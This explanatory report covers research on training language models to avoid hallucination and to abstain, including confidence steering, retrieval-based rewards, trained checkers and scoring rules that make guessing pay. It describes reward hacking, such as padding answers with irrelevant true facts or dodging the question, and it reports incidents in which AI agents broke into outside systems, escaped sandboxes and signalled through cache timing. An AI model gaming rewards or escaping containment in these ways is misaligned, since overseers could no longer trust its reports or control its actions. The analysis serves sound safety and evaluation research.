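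Agreement is more useful where errors are partly independent. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) cites a study by Schoenegger and colleagues in which 12 models and 925 people forecast the answers to 31 yes-or-no questions. The models' median forecasts were statistically indistinguishable from the human crowd's, though 31 questions are too few to show that the two crowds were equally good. But a search can't find the result of an event that hasn't happened, so agreement may be the best guide available until it does.

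Developers can also ask one model the same question many times. As *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) explains, answers that the training data support well tend to cluster, while guesses scatter. Farquhar and colleagues measure the scatter with semantic entropy, which groups answers by meaning. In its simplest form it is

H = −Σ p_k ln p_k,

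where p_k is the share of answers in group k. If all ten answers give the same year, H is 0. If they give five different years twice each, H is about 1.6, which is a useful warning that the model is guessing. But a model that has learned a misconception or an outdated fact may repeat it every time, and then H is also 0. According to the nutrition paper, Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found polling of this kind to be an unreliable guide to truth for much the same reason.

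The last alternative is the model's internal confidence, which a developer with access to the model can read during training with very little extra work. It looks especially promising for training models to abstain because there is evidence that they already act on it.

### Confidence and abstention in GPT-4o and Gemma

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability it assigned to its chosen option. GPT-4o answered 63.7% correctly. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a prompt that advised caution. GPT-4o answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on 56.6%.

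GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted its abstentions in the second far better than the question's difficulty did. At about 77% confidence, it was as likely to abstain as to answer, and each ten-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. In a further round, the team told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence fell below a stated threshold, and it abstained more often as the threshold rose.

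These results show that confidence predicts abstention in GPT-4o, but testing directly whether it causes abstention requires changing the confidence inside the model. The team needed access to a model's internals to do this, so it used Google's Gemma 3 27B. It averaged Gemma's activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt, separately over 25 high-confidence cases and 25 low-confidence cases, then took the difference between the two averages. Without any change, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of new questions. Adding the difference to its activations cut abstention to 7.0% at full strength, and subtracting it raised abstention to 66.5%.

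This is good evidence that something like confidence drives abstention in Gemma. However, the team chose the high-confidence cases by the gap between Gemma's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining, so the difference they added may partly encode a general readiness to abstain.

For training, it matters more that the models based abstention on their confidence, whether or not that confidence was justified. When GPT-4o could abstain, it gave 229 fewer wrong answers but also 337 fewer right ones, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose only to 69.1%. Gemma's activations just before it answered weakly predicted correctness, ranking a right answer above a wrong one 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Kumaran and colleagues found no evidence that Gemma's abstentions used any further information about whether its answers were right.

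Checking whether a model's confidence is justified requires labels from outside the model. To correct GPT-4o's raw probabilities, the team needed another 1,000 questions with known answers. They used temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant before turning them into probabilities. They chose the constant that best matched confidence to accuracy, which they could not have found from the raw probabilities alone. For GPT-4o the constant was 4.1, which lowers a raw confidence of 99% to 57% if the remaining 1% is spread evenly over the other three options.

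However, finding that constant took only 1,000 labels, which people could prepare without a live checker. This counts against the premise that every output needs its own label. But training changes the weights, so an old correction may stop working. Rewarding confidence directly might only make the model more confident.

### Labels first, training afterwards

Several teams have used a limited number of outside labels to build detectors from a model's internal signals, usually with a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations. In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023), probes trained on human labels identified responses with hallucinations better than a professional annotator on all three tasks tested. The detector in *Mixture-of-Expert Blocks Contain Strong Hallucination Detection Signals* (2026) trains without human labels. Instead, a judge model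 labels answers to a continuing stream of questions by comparing them with reference evidence, so developers can keep updating the detector.

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to calculate the reward. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search labelled claims in long answers, and the team trained probes on Gemma 3 12B's activations to predict those labels. They trained two more probes on Gemini's grades of sample attempts to withdraw or correct false claims. During reinforcement learning, these two probes scored Gemma's new attempts using activations from a frozen copy of the original model, which made it harder for the model to learn to exploit them. Calculating the rewards for 300 training steps cost about $3,818, and the team estimated that using Gemini with search would have cost $344,064.

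The complete system reduced hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 of those percentage points came from the model making fewer errors on its own. The rest depended on probes that kept flagging claims while the model answered, and on choosing the best of 32 attempted corrections. Gemini also graded the final results, so only some manual checks could have caught its consistent errors.

Li and colleagues also removed search from reinforcement learning, but their aim was to make long answers both accurate and full. They prepared the labels in four steps:

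1. The original model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, answers each training question eight times.
2. A second model splits the answers into single claims.
3. A checker, the larger Qwen2.5-72B, compares each claim with ten passages from a copy of Wikipedia saved in July 2025. It marks the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.
4. The supported claims, without duplicates and minor details, become a checklist of about eleven facts per question. Supported and refuted claims are also the training data for a truthfulness model, which scores any claim from 0 to 1 without looking anything up.

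Suppose a new answer agrees with c facts on the checklist, contradicts d and omits m, and the truthfulness model gives its claims an average score of s. In the version with the best overall balance, the factual part of the reward is

R = ¼ · c/(c + d + m) + ¼ · c/(c + d) + ½ · s.

The term c/(c + d + m) rewards covering the checklist, and c/(c + d) rewards getting those facts right. The score s applies to every claim in the answer, including those not on the checklist. Without the checklist, the model became more accurate but left much more out. Smaller rewards and penalties keep the answers readable, properly formatted and reasonably short.

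The table gives results for the 14-billion-parameter model. FActScore is the average share of an answer's claims that Wikipedia supports, and LongFact is a set of questions that call for long factual answers. The last column is calculated from the recall scores, which count at most 64 supported claims per answer.

| Reward used in training | FActScore | Supported share of claims, LongFact | Supported claims per answer, LongFact |
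|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 46.8% | 68.5% | 39 |
| Model's own confidence | 52.0% | 71.8% | 15 |
| FActScore, calculated during training | 54.8% | 69.0% | 41 |
| Checklist and truthfulness model | 61.2% | 70.4% | 50 |

Training on the model's own confidence improved accuracy, which is evidence against the third premise. But accuracy rose largely because the model made fewer claims, and its LongFact answers contained fewer than half as many supported claims as before.

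The checklist method did better than checking during training on all three measures in the table, but not for every starting model. When Li and colleagues started with an already fine-tuned model, the FActScore reward produced a higher FActScore (57.6% against 55.7%) but less complete answers. The checklist method was much faster in either case. A training step took about 212 seconds, compared with 1,141 for the FActScore reward, so the time saved would make up for the 20 hours of preparation after about 78 steps.

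Li and colleagues describe their training as free of external retrieval, which is accurate for the reinforcement learning stage. Before that stage, though, the checker compared about 693,000 of the 14-billion-parameter model's claims with Wikipedia. This outside checking happened only once, before the model wrote the answers being scored, and the model could still learn from the resulting labels, so a search for every new output is evidently not essential.

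Replacing the search with a truthfulness model makes the labels less reliable. The truthfulness model was right 83.5% of the time on a test with equal numbers of supported and refuted claims. The original model scored 81.0% on the same test after seeing a few examples, so most of this ability was probably already in its weights. Refuted claims are much rarer in practice, making up 4.6% of the claims that the checker could decide. At that rate, if the truthfulness model is equally accurate on both kinds of claim, about four in five of the claims it rejects would be true. Averaging over a long answer can still produce a useful reward, but the verdict on any one claim is weak evidence.

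Advance checking doesn't solve the problem of missing sources either. For about 17% of the claims, the checker had too little information to decide, and Li and colleagues left these claims out of both the checklist and the truthfulness model's training data.

The evaluation may also overstate the gains. Qwen2.5-72B provided the labels and was also the checker in all four factual tests, and FActScore used the same copy of Wikipedia, so some of the improvement could come from learning what this checker accepts. GPT-4.1, which is from another company, judged the new model's LongFact answers better than the original's in 94.6% of comparisons. This is somewhat reassuring, but GPT-4.1 was asked to consider completeness as well as accuracy and may have favoured the fuller answers.

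The labels are also limited by their date. Li and colleagues say they chose to keep the model within what it already knew because they wanted it to express that knowledge honestly, not learn new facts. This is a serious objection to the case for live sources, because if abstention depends on what a model knows, one thorough check of its knowledge might be enough until the next model. The objection is strong for fixed facts, such as the opening date of a bridge, but weaker for facts that can change before the next model, such as the name of a prime minister. Even then, a model might learn from old labels that its knowledge of officeholders goes out of date, and search or abstain when asked about them.

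### Objections to the other premises

The first premise is too broad, because some faults are visible in the text. An answer may contradict itself or add two numbers wrongly, and a program can penalise either error without consulting a source. Deception also depends on what the model takes to be true, which no web page records.

The second premise assumes that a model needs labels on the same kind of output that developers want to improve. Training on tasks with exact answers, such as mathematics, might teach habits of confidence that carry over to open-ended questions. If so, developers could use outside labels mainly for testing and would need far fewer of them.

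The fourth premise looks stronger than it did when checking was slow. Chen and colleagues cut the time needed to check a long answer with Google Search from about two minutes to less than five seconds, using 32 high-end processors. But a faster checker still has no access to unpublished records and can still be misled by a planted page, so the net effect of live search on a trained model is uncertain.

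A direct test would train two copies of a model with the same checker, one using a saved copy of the web and the other using live pages. Comparing them separately on facts that had and hadn't changed since the save date would show how much the live sources contributed. Neither Li and colleagues nor Prasad and colleagues ran this comparison.

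## Using live search results as a training reward

The closest evidence comes from two projects that used web pages to reward each new answer a model wrote during training. A team at Meta searched Google during training, while a team from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and Carnegie Mellon University checked new answers against pages saved beforehand. Both teams' models made far fewer unsupported claims afterwards, but both teams found that a model can also raise this kind of reward by giving worse answers.

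### From verdicts to weights

The full procedure has six steps:

1. The model being trained writes several answers to one question.
2. A second model splits each answer into single claims and rewrites them so that each makes sense on its own.
3. A program searches the web for each claim and collects passages from the results.
4. A checker compares the claim with the passages and decides whether they support it.
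5. A formula turns the verdicts into one reward for each answer.
6. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that answers with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely.

For the last step, both teams used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation. In its simplest form, it subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If the four answers in a group receive rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5, the average is 0.75, so the best answer gets +0.15 and the worst gets −0.25. The algorithm then makes every token of the best answer more likely and every token of the worst one less likely.

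The model therefore never receives the verdicts on individual claims. Training makes true sentences in low-scoring answers less likely and false sentences in high-scoring answers more likely. Over thousands of questions these errors should mostly cancel out, because false claims appear more often in low-scoring answers. When all the answers to a question earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

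### Google searches during training

Chen and colleagues at Meta wanted to reduce unsupported claims by reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. On six sets of questions that call for long factual answers, the share of unsupported claims was on average about 10 percentage points higher for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 than for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without reasoning training. The team suspects this happens because developers train reasoning mainly on mathematics and code and neglect factual accuracy.

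The team first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on about 3,000 questions, using the most accurate of ten sample answers to each. It then trained the model with reinforcement learning on about 4,000 more questions. The larger Llama 3.3 70B split the new answers into claims and checked each claim against Google results. Only this checker could search, so the model being trained had to answer from its weights.

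The checking procedure came from an existing tool called VeriScore, which worked through an answer one sentence at a time. The team cut the time per answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds by processing all the sentences together and all the claims together, and by running the searches in parallel. At the new speed, checking the run's 16,000 answers one after another would take about 22 hours instead of 22 days.

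If an answer makes T claims and the checker finds support for F of them, the reward is

R = F/(T + 1) + λ·log(1 + F) + μ·(1 if a judge prefers the answer to a reference answer, otherwise 0).

An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead. The first term is close to the share of claims with support. Adding 1 to T avoids division by zero but favours longer answers, since one supported claim out of one scores 0.5 and ten out of ten score 0.91. The second term rewards detail, though each further claim adds less than the one before. For the third term, a language model compares the quality and relevance of the answer with those of an answer from the original model. The constants λ and μ weight the second and third terms.

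A large λ can make detail outweigh accuracy. Suppose λ is 0.1, and leave out the third term. An answer with ten claims, all true and supported, scores

10/11 + 0.1·log(11) ≈ 1.149.

An answer with 36 claims, of which 30 are true and supported and six are false, scores

30/37 + 0.1·log(31) ≈ 1.154.

The answer with six false claims gets the higher reward. With λ at 0.01, it would get 0.845 and the other answer would get 0.933. The detail term also makes adding less certain claims worthwhile. When all ten claims in an answer have support and λ is 0, adding an eleventh raises the expected reward only if it has at least a 91% chance of support. With λ at 0.1, an 82% chance is enough.

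Without the third term, a model can also score well by changing the subject. At the extreme, it could answer every question with the same accurate Wikipedia article. The model did something similar in the team's early experiments. When asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", it replied that he was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

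The team measured the problem by training with different values of λ and μ. The table gives averages over the six question sets. For the last column, GPT-4o compared each model's answers with the original model's, so a figure below 50% means the answers became worse overall.

| Training | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Answers GPT-4o preferred |
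|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| λ = 0, μ = 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| λ = 0.01, μ = 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| λ = 0, μ = 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| λ = 0.01, μ = 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model trained with a small detail bonus and no preference term had the highest share of supported claims, but GPT-4o rated its answers lowest. Chen and colleagues found that the model had added general statements that were true but less relevant to the question.

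The main result comes from the model with λ at 0 and μ at 0.1, which excludes the detail term. Its average hallucination rate, the share of claims without support, fell from 55.0% to 31.9%. The improvement ranged from 19 percentage points on one question set to 33 on another. On biographies, 53% of claims still had no support after training. Raising λ to 0.1 added about 15 supported claims to each answer, but also about six unsupported ones.

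These results strongly support using search to label answers, but they are weaker evidence for searching during training. Chen and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of its own earlier answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. The checker labelled the pairs once, before this stage began, and 67.8% of the resulting model's claims had support, almost the same as with live checking. GPT-4o chose its answers only 37.8% of the time, but the team had selected the pairs by accuracy and length alone, and also checking relevance might have prevented some of the decline.

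For the final tests, the team used the original VeriScore, which extracts and judges claims with different models from the version used in training. This makes it less likely that the trained model had just learned to score well with one particular checker. But both versions follow the same procedure and rely on Google, so they could share mistakes, and the team did not have people verify the claims.

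### Rewarding answers that no page contradicts

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) replaces counting claims with a check for whether any page contradicts the answer. Its binary retrieval-augmented reward is 1 if the checker finds no contradiction anywhere in the answer and 0 if it finds one. An answer with one wrong date therefore gets the same reward as an answer full of errors, while a claim that the pages don't mention doesn't lower the reward.

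The questions came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. For each question, the team searched Google using a reference answer and saved up to ten pages. It dropped questions with fewer than three pages. During training, a keyword search picked the eight passages most relevant to each new answer. Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, then compared these passages with the whole answer at once.

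The team trained two smaller Qwen3 models this way and compared the results with other methods. In the table, the long-answer rate is the share of claims without support. The short-answer rate is the share of questions the model answered wrongly when it was allowed to reply "I don't know".

| Training method | Qwen3-8B, long answers | Qwen3-8B, short answers | Qwen3-4B, long answers | Qwen3-4B, short answers |
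|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 66.2% | 68.7% |
| Fine-tuning on the most accurate answers | 60.9% | 60.2% | 63.8% | 69.2% |
| Direct preference optimisation | 53.4% | 57.2% | 58.7% | 68.5% |
| Reward from a judge without search | 65.4% | 58.4% | 68.1% | 67.2% |
| Reward from VeriScore (continuous) | 40.6% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 62.2% |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 37.7% | 41.9% |

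On long answers from the 8-billion-parameter model, the binary reward beat the continuous one by only three points, and almost all of that came from biographies. The difference was much larger for short answers and for the smaller model. Training with the judge that had no search made long answers less accurate, but the team had asked that judge to rate overall quality, so the result is weak evidence of how well a model could check facts from its own weights.

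Direct preference optimisation did much worse here than at Meta, where it nearly matched reinforcement learning on accuracy. The two teams used different models and questions, so it is unclear how much a model gains from having its newest answers checked.

The binary reward seems to have preserved answer quality better than the VeriScore reward. On AlpacaEval, where a language model judges answers to everyday requests, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 54.7 to 53.9 with the binary reward and to 42.2 with the VeriScore reward. Its average over ten tests of general ability rose from 61.6 to 62.2 with the binary reward. The team watched these tests during training and stopped if any score fell by more than 10%, so the stable scores partly reflect this stopping rule.

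The comparison is also less decisive than it looks, because the VeriScore reward appears to have had no preference term, and Meta's experiments had already shown that answers get worse without one. The result favours the binary reward over one that measures only supported claims, but it doesn't show that the binary reward would beat Meta's full formula.

The binary reward is harder to exploit, plausibly because an answer with no contradictions already gets the highest possible score, so padding it with safe facts gains nothing. Chen, Asai and colleagues tested this by changing one part of the design at a time. They tried a VeriScore reward with a pass mark of 50%, a reward equal to the share of claims that no page contradicted, and a rating from 0 to 10 by the same checker. All three made the answers worse. With the second, for example, the model added true but less relevant statements. The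 design seems to need both a verdict on the whole answer and a score without partial credit.

An all-or-nothing score gives the model less to learn from on hard questions. The team sampled eight answers to each question. If each answer has a 5% chance of containing no contradiction, all eight will score 0 about 66% of the time, and the model will learn nothing from that question, even if some answers are much better than others.

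The reward also made the model decline to answer more often. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it receives a reward of 1. Under Meta's formula, it gets nothing from the first two terms because it contains no claims. After training, Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short questions about well-known and obscure subjects. Its wrong answers fell from 71.2% of all questions to 26.8%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. These figures imply that its right answers fell only from about 20% to 18% of all questions.

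The model abstained on 27.5% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Wrong answers fell from 50.0% to 28.3%, and right answers from about 49% to 44%. When the team made the model answer every question, it was about as accurate on both sets as it had been before training, so the training had not erased what it knew.

A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would earn the maximum reward. A penalty for drifting from the original model's behaviour, similar to the one in WebGPT, prevents this. In one experiment with the penalty's weight at 0.001, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers, and raising the weight to 0.003 stopped this. The right value probably depends on the model, because the main run with Qwen3-8B used 0.001 without this problem. Its biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the average number of correct claims fell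 only from 8.8 to 8.6.

The most serious weakness of the binary reward is that it cannot penalise an invention that no page contradicts. Under the checker's instructions, an answer with information missing from the pages still earns 1 as long as nothing in them conflicts with it. For example, a model could invent a teacher, a scholarship and a house in Lyon for a minor painter and still earn 1 if the saved pages don't mention the painter's education or homes.

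How often this happens depends on how well the pages cover the subject. If the pages contradict each false claim with probability c, independently of the others, an answer with m false claims still earns 1 with probability

(1 − c)^m.

If c is 0.5, an answer with five false claims would pass only 3% of the time. For an obscure subject, c might be 0.05, and the same answer would pass 77% of the time. The reward is therefore weakest on subjects with little written about them, where readers also find it hardest to spot made-up claims.

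The test results suggest that this did not undo the benefits of training. The team measured hallucination in long answers by counting every unsupported claim as an error, even if nothing contradicted it. More than a third of the model's claims were still unsupported after training, but the rate on this stricter measure fell from 61.9% to 37.5%, so the model cannot simply have replaced contradicted claims with inventions that no page mentioned.

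The method also relies on saved pages rather than live search results. The team collected the pages once, choosing them to match the reference answer. If a new answer raised a different point, the saved pages might not cover it, and the method would not search again. A new prime minister or a corrected casualty figure would not affect the reward until someone collected the pages again.

### Training the checker

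Both reward methods depend on the checker's judgement, which developers can also train. *Veri-R1* (He, Qian and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to teach small models to verify claims. Each model receives one claim, writes a plan and can search up to three times. It then labels the claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and lists the passages it relied on.

The training data came from two existing collections in which each claim had a label and a list of the passages needed to judge it. The reward has three parts: up to 2 points for the right label, up to 1 for choosing the right passages, and 1 for following the required format. The passage score is the number of correct passages chosen, divided by the number of distinct passages in either the model's list or the correct one.

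For a claim that is supported or refuted, a correct label earns the full 2 points only if the model also found all the correct passages, and 1 point if it found more than half. A correct guess with no evidence earns only the format point. Suppose four passages settle a claim, and the model labels it correctly but lists three of them and one irrelevant passage. It earns 1 point for the label, 3/5 for the evidence and 1 for the format, a total of 2.6 out of 4.

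When the team removed this condition, the share of a Qwen model's answers that included all the correct passages dropped sharply after about 60 training steps. The model had learned to guess the label after checking only part of a claim, and its guesses were often right. Reward hacking can therefore affect the checker as well as the model it is meant to check.

After training with the full reward, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 gave the right label and exactly the right evidence for 49.1% of claims in FEVER, up from 19.0%. FEVER is a standard set of mostly one-sentence claims, and the model had not trained on it. On FEVEROUS, a more complex set, the figure rose from 16.9% to 28.9%. The trained model scored higher on this measure than an untrained model more than twice its size on all five datasets, though only narrowly on one. Fine-tuning on worked examples from GPT-4o hardly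 helped.

That would still make it a weak source of rewards. On the four datasets with three labels, the trained model chose the right label for 61% to 70% of claims, compared with 33% for guessing. Refuted claims were generally the hardest. On FEVEROUS, the model found the right label and evidence for 30.3% of supported claims but 11.2% of refuted ones. To refute a claim, a checker has to find a passage that conflicts with it, and a general search for the subject may not return one. This is a particular problem for the binary reward, because a false answer passes when the checker misses the contradiction.

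Larger models made another kind of mistake. The untrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen model often labelled claims as refuted when there was too little information to decide. A binary reward based on those labels would penalize true answers. He and colleagues also found that low-confidence "supported" or "refuted" verdicts usually had low accuracy, so a developer could leave them out of the reward.

The labels in these collections still came from outside the model, but one trained checker can judge any number of new answers.

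### Cost and rewards that change between runs

Meta's checker used 32 of the 72 high-end processors in the reinforcement learning run, leaving 40 for everything else. If the training answers were about as long as the test answers, the run produced roughly 640,000 claims. One search per claim, at Anthropic's price of $10 per 1,000 searches, would add about $6,400. That is affordable for a small model trained on 4,000 questions, but the cost rises in proportion to the number of claims.

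Saving pages beforehand avoids most of this. In the binary-reward experiment, the model could answer the same question up to 32 times during training, and the checker used the same saved pages each time. The checker also assessed each whole answer in one pass, which let it process two to four times as many answers as VeriScore in the same time.

Another advantage of saved pages is that they don't change during training. With a live search, two identical answers can earn different rewards because a website was briefly down or the search engine had reordered its results. Suppose both answers make 20 supported claims, but the search for one of the second answer's claims fails. Under the first term of Meta's formula, the rewards are 0.952 and 0.905, and the training algorithm will treat this as a real difference in quality. Live results also make an experiment hard to repeat, since the web will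 have changed if someone reruns it a year later.

Random differences of this kind mainly slow training, because they average out over many answers. Consistent errors are more harmful. If planted pages make the checker find support for false claims on an obscure topic more often than for true ones, the reward will train the model to make the false claims.

A developer could reduce the random differences without giving up live search. For example, the training program could search once for all the answers to a question, check them against the same evidence, and search again only when the question next comes up. He and colleagues avoided the problem by using a fixed collection of documents. They list this as a limitation, since real checking draws on a much larger and constantly changing body of text.

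### Network access for the checker and for the model

A model without network access can still be trained with a live checker. In Meta's experiment, the model could only write text, some of which became search queries. It could not open a website, fill in a form or run a program. In WebGPT, by contrast, the model browsed the web but the reward model did not.

Giving the trained model its own network connection could also teach it to notice what it doesn't know, write a useful query and judge the results. Chen and colleagues suggest this as the next step for long answers. But a capable model with a connection can affect systems its developer doesn't control.

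In 2026 this risk led OpenAI to change how it trains its most advanced models. After its AI agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It reported "great cost and delays" from the stricter security that followed. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the new controls would add an average of 20% to the computing needed for some parts of training.

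In a second incident, in September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and reached the live internet. In one test described in The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet*, agents in separate environments exchanged information through tiny differences in the timing of a processor's memory cache.

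OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, using a stored, indexed copy of web pages for browsing training. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reports that the policy will remain until safeguards improve enough to justify wider access. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported on 24 November that Anthropic had taken a narrower step, temporarily suspending some tests that gave its models internet access.

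OpenAI's stated reasons concern what a model could do with a network connection, so they apply less to a checker on separate machines. Some risk would remain, because the checker's queries contain text that the model wrote, and a very capable model might learn to send information out through them. A developer could limit this risk by having the checker rewrite each claim in a fixed form and allowing it only to search and read.

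A stored copy that the developer refreshes regularly might be good enough for most claims. By the same rough formula, if an office changes hands every four years on average, a month-old page will still name the right person about 98% of the time. Such a copy would be useless for share prices or an election count in progress.

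## Abstention: training a model to say it does not know

Most tests of language models give "I don't know" the same score as a wrong answer, which encourages guessing. The binary retrieval-augmented reward encourages abstaining instead, because it scores "I don't know" the same as a correct answer. A score between those for wrong and correct answers can make abstaining worthwhile at whatever level of risk a developer chooses. This score is easy to calculate but harder to use in training, which still requires a way to identify wrong answers.

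### What counts as abstention

*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the term epistemic abstention for withholding an answer that is likely to be wrong, and studies it only on questions with verifiable answers.

Other replies can look like abstention. A model that won't explain how to make a nerve agent is refusing on safety grounds and may know the answer well. If a user asks who won the marathon at the 1940 Olympics, the model should reply that the Games did not take place, which is a correct answer. If a user asks whether a contract's notice period has expired but doesn't supply the contract, general knowledge can't settle the question.

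These cases need different labels in training. The developer's policy determines when a model should refuse, and a person can often spot a false premise or a missing document without knowing anything about the model. But whether a model should abstain when asked for a birth date depends on whether that model would get it wrong, so the right label differs between models and can change during training.

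A model can also give a partial answer, such as "sometime in autumn" instead of an exact date. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, treats partial answers as a separate category and leaves open how to score them.

### What one-off facts reveal about errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the most influential account of why models guess. Three researchers then at OpenAI and one at the Georgia Institute of Technology wrote it as a preprint and revised it for *Nature* in April 2026.

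The account begins with the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn from examples, but birthdays don't, so a model cannot work out a birthday it has never seen. The *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), estimates how often this happens from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text.

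Facts that appear only once in the training text indicate how many facts are missing from it. They are not themselves the errors, since a model could memorise them. A birdwatcher who has recorded 100 sightings, 20 of them of species seen only once, should expect roughly one in five further sightings to be of a new species. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text give a birthday found nowhere else in it, about 20% of the birthdays in more text of the same kind would be new to the model. A model that imitates the text will state birthdays for these people as often as the text does, and nearly all of them will be wrong.

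The exact result is a lower limit on the error rate, which holds with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, m is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to a question (364 for a birthday), and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model gives answers it rates as fairly probable and how often those answers appear in the training text. With s at 20% and δ at 0, the limit is about 18% for 100 million examples and about 8% for a million.

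The proof is in the publisher's supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. Its main step is to treat the birthdays missing from the training data as if they were picked at random after training. This doesn't change what the model is trained on, and it makes clear that no training method could have predicted those birthdays.

The theory fits the observation that models rarely get capital cities wrong, since every capital appears many times in the training text. It explains invented book references less well, because most published works also appear many times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

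The limit applies to a model that closely imitates its training text. Later training can avoid it by making the model abstain more often than the text does, which increases δ. In its companion article, *Why language models hallucinate*, OpenAI therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, but accepts that accuracy will never reach 100%, even with search, because some questions have no available answer. Ravikumar describes a compatible theorem by Bastounis and colleagues, which shows that a system that reasons consistently across rewordings must make infinitely many errors on some kinds of problem unless it can in effect say "I don't know". Ravikumar does not claim that today's models meet the theorem's definition of consistency.

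### When guessing pays

Developers can teach a model to abstain after the first stage of training, but most benchmarks don't reward it for doing so. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could score that response below an answer containing invented facts.

On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

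Suppose instead that a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs k points. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − (1 − p)k.

This is greater than 0, the score for abstaining, only when

p > k/(1 + k).

With a penalty k of 3 for a wrong answer, the model should answer only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right. (The 2025 preprint misprints this penalty as 2.) A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9 puts it at 90%. With no penalty the threshold is 0, so even a wild guess is worth making. At a penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini would average −0.05 points per question and o4-mini −0.56, so both would do better by never answering.

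A test can also give credit for abstaining. If abstaining earns a points, the threshold becomes

p > (a + k)/(1 + k).

Giving 0.75 for abstaining and nothing for an error therefore sets the same 75% threshold as a penalty of 3.

### Open rubrics

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the maximum load of a lift. A model can't adjust its caution to a penalty it isn't given, so they propose open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the question. They want existing benchmarks to include these rules because separate hallucination tests rarely influence the main rankings.

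They tried this in February 2026 on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions with four models, all since replaced by newer ones. They also tested a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and judges whether the answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. Each cell of the table shows the average score without this check, followed by the score with it.

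| Model | No penalty, rule not stated | Penalty of 1, rule not stated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

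Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the check lowered every model's score, so a developer who wanted a high ranking would leave it out. With a penalty of 1 for errors, the check raised every model's score whether or not the question stated the penalty, so this gain came from penalising errors rather than from stating the penalty. Stating the penalty had a separate benefit. Without the check, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

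The third column of scores is less persuasive. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that picked the better of the two answers. The small gains in this column show that choosing between two answers improves accuracy, not that the original check does.

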